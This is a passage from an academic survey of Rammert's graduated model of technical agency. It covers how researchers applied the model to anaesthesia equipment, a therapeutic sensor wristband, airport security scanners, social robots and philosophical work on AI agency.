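Sabine Thürmel also arranges agency along several dimensions. *The Participatory Turn* (2015) compares human and non-human actors by how active they are, how well they adapt and how they interact with others. Her scheme draws on Rammert's work and is the closest of the alternatives to his model. Like Schulz-Schaeffer's dimensions, hers have the advantage that an actor can rate highly in one respect and poorly in another. They differ from his in describing what an actor is capable of rather than dividing up a particular action.

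According to the German sociologist and practice theorist Stefan Hirschauer, one advantage of thinking of action as practice is that action no longer has to set humans apart. He describes levels of activity that apply to people as much as to things. A patient under anaesthetic takes part in an operation while doing almost nothing, and a person being driven to the station does less than the driver. Hirschauer's approach comes from the study of bodies and everyday interaction and does not depend on the 2002 model. It is a useful corrective to any scale on which humans automatically rank highest.

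In *Towards a middle-ground theory of agency for artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Louis Longin criticises two established positions. One ties agency to intentional mental states and so tends to exclude AI systems altogether, while the other defines it so broadly that very different systems all qualify. Because neither distinguishes between the capacities of different AI systems, Longin proposes a gradual concept of agency. His criticism closely parallels Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's objections to Collins and Kusch on one side and actor-network theory on the other, but he starts from the philosophy of action and his argument does not depend on theirs. Two disciplines reaching the same compromise is some evidence that the problem is real, though it does not show that the Berlin levels are the right ones.

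### Rammert on words and things

Rammert's later work focuses less on ranking individual devices. Rammert (2008) had already argued that researchers should treat a person and an advanced device as two sources of activity that respond to each other, rather than as a user and a passive tool. In *Doing Things with Words and Things*, Rammert (2024) develops this into a comparison between technology and language.

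The title alludes to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one. Rammert treats technical acts as a parallel way of making meaning. He also sees a similar history in language and technology, from signs and tools in practical use to codified collections of grammatical rules and technical means.

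Rammert takes the term "efficacy" from the French philosopher François Jullien and distinguishes two kinds. People experience the first directly, in the workings of material forces and causes, and ascribe the second when they describe something as a means to an established end. A brake pad slows a wheel whatever anyone thinks of it, but a traffic light regulates traffic only where people recognise it as a signal.

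This partly separates what a device can do from the status people give it, a distinction that the single word *Handlungsträgerschaft* had obscured. The comparison with language is limited, however, because a person who makes a promise has to keep it or explain why not, while a device takes on no similar obligation just because its operations have meaning. The objection about borrowed intentions therefore still stands.

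*Distributed Agency & Digital Technology* (2025), the English version of Rammert's *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* ("Technology, Action, Knowledge"), brings his approach together as a research programme. Its publisher describes the programme as "post-ANT", meaning that it moves beyond actor-network theory. The central question is "how autonomy and control are distributed and attributed across diverse agencies". Rammert pursues it through case studies of air traffic control, self-driving cars, video surveillance and systems of many software agents. In each case, who or what is able to intervene may differ from whom people regard as being in charge. For example, the person behind the wheel of a self-driving car may count as its driver while the software does nearly all the steering.

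## How researchers have used the model in studies of hospitals, robots and AI

Cornelius Schubert, a sociologist at the Technical University of Berlin, studied anaesthesia to examine how far the graduated model helps to describe the way people and equipment share a task. Under a general anaesthetic, drugs paralyse the patient's breathing muscles, so an anaesthetist or a machine has to take over the breathing. *Die Technik operiert mit* ("Technology Joins in the Operation"; Schubert 2011) draws on 67 operations that he observed on 29 days between 2001 and 2003. He observed 42 in a German university hospital and, for comparison, 25 in a small German hospital and an Australian university hospital. He took notes, filmed parts of the operations and interviewed doctors. In some interviews he played short clips of equipment going wrong and asked the doctors how typical the situation was and how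 they dealt with such faults.

### Breathing for the patient

Anaesthetists can ventilate a patient by squeezing a rubber bag, or they can set the volume and rate of the breaths on a machine, which delivers them with bellows. In both university hospitals, they used the bag while putting patients to sleep and waking them up, and the machine in between. In the small hospital, they squeezed the bag throughout because they could feel through it how deeply the patient was asleep. The patient's muscles push back less as the anaesthetic deepens, and the breathing reflex returns when the anaesthetic becomes too light.

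The machine breaks this contact, so doctors who use it look for other signs, such as small pupils, a dry forehead and red lips, or read the pulse, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from a monitor. Most do both. In the German hospitals the anaesthetist could always see the patient's head, while in the Australian one a cloth usually covered it. Yet the Australian hospital limited the monitors in its recovery room to a pulse oximeter and a blood pressure gauge, so that staff would learn to watch the patient directly.

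Schubert finds the idea of distributed action useful for studying surgery. A body normally breathes by itself, but during an operation the doctor, bag, valves, bellows and sensors perform this task together. The three levels help him much less, since nearly all the equipment stays on the lowest one, effecting change. An implantable defibrillator, which monitors the heart and gives a shock when the rhythm fails, comes closest to being able to act otherwise, but it too has only the options its makers gave it. The levels barely separate a stethoscope from a magnetic resonance scanner, though the two instruments are very different. He concludes that the model starts "too high" for medical equipment, whereas actor-network theory starts "too low" because it treats every device's part in the action alike.

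The poor fit has a historical reason. Schubert's survey of German research on science and technology, *In the Middle of Things* (2011), links the model to a debate that began in the 1990s about distributed artificial intelligence, meaning systems of many co-operating programs. German sociologists had written about everyday devices before that, but these devices received little attention in the new debate.

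Schubert also tried Rammert's separate scale for machines, which has finer steps. He combined it with four respects in which a device can be active: driving itself, running automatically, sensing its surroundings and following a flexible program. The defibrillator counts as active in the first two respects and reactive in the others, a difference the three levels don't show. But this scale measures only how much a device does by itself, so it ranks the ventilator above the bag, although the anaesthetists in the small hospital preferred the bag because it gave them more information about the patient.

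### When the equipment misbehaves

Schubert describes what the levels left out by looking at how much of a task a device takes over, how unruly it is, and how closely it connects the bodies of patient and doctor. He took the idea of unruly technology from the sociologist of science Brian Wynne, who argued that modern technical systems regularly depart from the rules for using them.

In one operation, a ventilator displayed oxygen values for the patient's exhaled air that the anaesthetist believed were wrong. The anaesthetist suspected a badly calibrated sensor but did not know how to reset it, and the instructions on the machine did not help. After a short discussion, the anaesthetist and a nurse pulled the sensor out and left it in the room air for three minutes, which solved the problem. They had to ventilate the patient by hand in the meantime because the ventilator does not run without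 its sensor.

Other faults are harder to recognise. An anaesthetist told Schubert about pumps that deliver strong circulatory drugs in surges instead of evenly. The patient's blood pressure then rises and falls on the monitor, which looks like a problem with the patient. Doctors only think to change the pump if they already know about this fault. A heart monitor can also count each beat twice and display a pulse of 180, and a doctor who trusted the number might give a drug to slow a heart that is beating normally.

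The pump shows a gap in the model's middle level. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer connect unpredictability with having alternatives. The pump is unpredictable, and doctors have to adjust to it, but it has no alternatives to choose from. Schubert notes that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer pay hardly any attention to this kind of resistance. He almost stretches their term to cover it when he writes that medical technology can act otherwise only to a limited extent or unintentionally.

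On the whole, the levels added little to what Schubert could have said about the equipment in plainer words. His working paper *Störungen und Improvisation* ("Disruptions and Improvisation"; Schubert 2016) returns to the faulty pump and explains it without needing the levels, using the philosopher John Dewey's view that practical activity is always uncertain. However, Schubert had applied the levels mostly to devices, and they are also meant for people. When an anaesthetist switches to the ventilator, the machine takes over the ventilation, but the anaesthetist can still change the settings or go back to the bag. The distinction between effecting change and being able to act otherwise describes this division of work well.

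### A wristband against compulsive washing

Schubert's verdict also reflects the equipment of the time. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, the sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner (2026) describe health technology that can diagnose diseases, predict risks, develop personalised therapies and monitor patients remotely. Their main example is a modest sensor wristband for a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

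They call the boy Noah and base his story on two research projects about sensor-assisted psychotherapy, condensing the observations to avoid data protection problems. Noah learns to wash his hands carefully when the COVID-19 pandemic begins. Two years later he cannot stop, lets nobody else use his soap and wants his father to use a different sink. After three more years he begins therapy, and the family hears about a study of a wristband that measures skin conductance and variations in heart rate. When his stress rises, the wristband gives him a gentle impulse as a signal to use mental strategies against the urge to wash.

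Kropp and Renner use the word "co-agency" for what the boy Noah, his wristband and his therapists bring about together. They argue that people can behave automatically and devices can work towards a purpose, so one cannot simply assign purposes to people and automatic behaviour to machines. Noah's washing began as a sensible precaution and is now almost automatic. The wristband, which may learn to adjust its own warning thresholds, is meant to help him make conscious decisions again. In their view, nobody in this network can be responsible alone, because therapists, technicians and parents each understand and control only part of what happens.

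The arrangement can also go wrong without any technical fault. If the family learned from the wristband which situations upset Noah and started avoiding them, the therapists would consider this a setback, since avoidance strengthens the fear. Kropp and Renner therefore want therapists to be able to judge a patient's progress with and without the sensor data. Speaking about ventilation, one of Schubert's anaesthetists similarly said that doctors should still be able to work by hand when the technology fails.

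Most of the theory in the article comes from Latour, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering and the organisation researcher Paul Leonardi. Kropp and Renner cite Rammert's later work on distributed agency in general terms and take the term "transactive" from the 2002 text. They do not use the three levels.

Kropp and Renner also apply "transactive" much more broadly than Rammert did. They use it for a wristband that improves its own warnings, whereas Rammert kept the word for systems that can rethink their own ends and means. Noah's wristband may change when it warns him, but other people decided what the warnings are for. The same distinction would resolve a contradiction in the article, where they write that "technology cannot change itself" even though their wristband may adjust its own thresholds.

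The three levels would have helped to describe Noah himself. His washing has effects, and it makes sense to say that he fears germs and wants to feel calmer, but he finds it very hard to do anything else. The therapy is meant to restore his ability to act otherwise. His case also fits the model poorly, because each level is supposed to build on the one below, yet he has reasons for what he does and few alternatives. Schulz-Schaeffer's later dimensions, which do not build on one another, fit him better. However, a composite case can only illustrate such points, not show how often a wristband gives children back some control or makes them dependent on it.

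### Three machines at the airport

The Berlin Script Collective, a reading group that included Schubert, carried out the most direct test of Rammert's machine scale. In *Comparing scripts and scripting comparisons*, Gläser, Guagnin and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare how different devices influence their users. They start from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's term "script", meaning the expectations about users and their behaviour that designers build into a device. Their standard example is an old type of Berlin house key. Tenants can pull it out of the lock only after locking the door behind them, so the landlord does not have to keep reminding them to lock it.

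The group used its method to examine two opposing claims. The sociologists Johannes Weyer and Stephan Cramer had studied a container terminal and concluded that increasingly autonomous technology turns people into passive observers who must adapt to it. Rammert had written that at higher levels of technical agency, the relation between people and devices shifts from "simple instrumentality to manifold interactivity". The group took this to mean that people gain room for action.

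They compared three machines from the point of view of the security officers who operate them, drawing on a study of airport security by one of their members, Fabia Schäufele.

| Machine | Level on Rammert's scale, according to the group | How a suspicious item comes to light | Officer's room for manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector | Semi-active | The machine raises an alarm | Little |
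| X-ray scanner for luggage | Re-active | The officer interprets a coloured image | Significant |
| Body scanner | Pro-active | The machine marks places on a drawn figure | Little |

An officer at the luggage scanner can run the belt back, let the bag through or send it to be searched by hand. This takes training, and superiors sometimes insert false images to check on their staff. At the other two machines, the officer starts the process and responds to the signal, because security rules require a response to every alarm. The officer therefore has more discretion at the luggage scanner, the second machine, than at the first or third. Gläser and colleagues conclude that both claims are too simple.

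This result depends on how they ranked the machines. They call the luggage scanner re-active because it uses images in a feedback loop, but the officer completes that loop by looking at the image and deciding what to do. In Rammert's brake example, the feedback instrument is part of the machine. A metal detector responds to metal without anyone's help, so one could well call it re-active and rank the luggage scanner below it. The officer would then have the most freedom at the lowest-ranked machine and little at the other two, which would support Weyer and Cramer. If careful researchers can defend either order for such familiar machines, the scale is too imprecise for this kind of test.

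Rammert's sentence probably does not predict more freedom for users either. People can interact a great deal with a machine that leaves them few choices, for example when they install software by clicking through a fixed series of questions.

The three-level model might have served the group better than the machine scale. The group's "room for manoeuvre" is close to the ability to act otherwise, which researchers can look for in the officer as well as in the scanner. An officer who has to follow the body scanner's signal contributes hardly more alternatives at that moment than the metal detector does. Still, researchers can learn most of this by asking who decides whether an item is suspicious. Gläser and colleagues include this question among their seven dimensions as the distribution of control, along with how visible the script is to users and how specific its purpose is.

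### Robots and conversational agents

Robots that work or talk with people should be a good case for the model's upper levels, which hospital equipment hardly reached. They also raise the problem of intentions again. Häußling (2008), in *Die zwei Naturen sozialer Aktivität* ("The Two Natures of Social Activity"), writes that sociologists who treat technical devices as social actors must either tie the devices' activity to intentions, if only "as-if" intentions, or set the question of intention aside afterwards. He cites Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer for the second option. They could reply that they treat people's use of intentional words as evidence. But a researcher who reports that a robot "wants" to recharge its battery still has to explain whether this describes the robot's program or how people talk about the robot.

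In his doctoral research, Florian Muhle, a sociologist who trained at Bielefeld, studied whether and how humanoid machines can become social actors, according to his profile at the Austrian research centre IFZ. He combined theory with empirical work on computer-mediated communication and was particularly interested in embodied conversational agents, which are programs that talk to people through an artificial body.

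Researchers can apply the model's rule of holding machines to the same standard as people by studying users' conversations with programs. A user who rephrases a question after a strange answer may be treating the program as a partner who misunderstood, but if the user restarts it, they are treating it as a faulty device again. A researcher could record such moments without first deciding what the program is.

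The model has a limitation in studies of conversation. It belongs to action theory and is designed to describe what each participant contributes to an action, but much of a conversation depends on how each participant responds to what the other has just said. The front matter of *Soziale Robotik* ("Social Robotics"), a textbook edited by Muhle (2023), lists separate chapters on the sociality of robots, from the perspective of action theory, and on sociality with robots, from the perspective of communication theory. A robot could rank low on all three levels and still keep a conversation going, because the person talking to it makes most of the effort.

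### What reached readers in English

Philosophical work on AI has so far relied less on the model. In *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, Schreiber (2024) argues that AI systems are no longer merely passive tools and lists the five steps of Rammert's machine scale in a footnote. He does not assign any AI system to a step, and his argument does not depend on the footnote.

Schreiber defines agency as the ability to influence an environment and bring about effects, and he describes his approach as a productive reception of actor-network theory. To distinguish agency from mere causation, he requires the agent to be the author of the effect, although an author need not be a person. He gives no test for whether an effect has an author or only a cause. The model's middle level could provide one, because a system that selects among possible responses does more than cause effects as a falling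 stone does.

He also holds that the agency of people and machines is mainly a matter of participation, not distribution, so recognising it in machines takes nothing away from people. This is persuasive as a point about how we use the word "agent", but the airport study suggests that it does not extend to control, because the officer stops interpreting the image once the body scanner does it.

Schreiber cites Rammert's 2008 English paper, as do Gläser and colleagues, and both use its machine scale but not its three levels. The scale is probably easier to borrow because it consists of five adjectives and needs little theory. Schrape, who revised the levels in 2025, is an exception.

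Language is another obstacle. In his survey, Schubert mentions briefly, without giving figures, the "underrepresentation of German contributions" to science and technology studies in English. He admits that he adds to the problem by citing few of German authors' English publications. He also reports that many German sociologists found actor-network theory "too flat" because they wanted their concepts to distinguish people, technology and nature from the start.

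The language barrier cannot explain everything, though. Kropp, Renner and Schreiber all work at German universities, cite German sources and had access to Rammert's work, but when they wrote about AI for an international readership, they still built their arguments mainly on actor-network theory and related approaches. The two studies that applied Rammert's concepts to observed cases, in the operating theatre and at the airport, both came from the Technical University of Berlin, where he taught.
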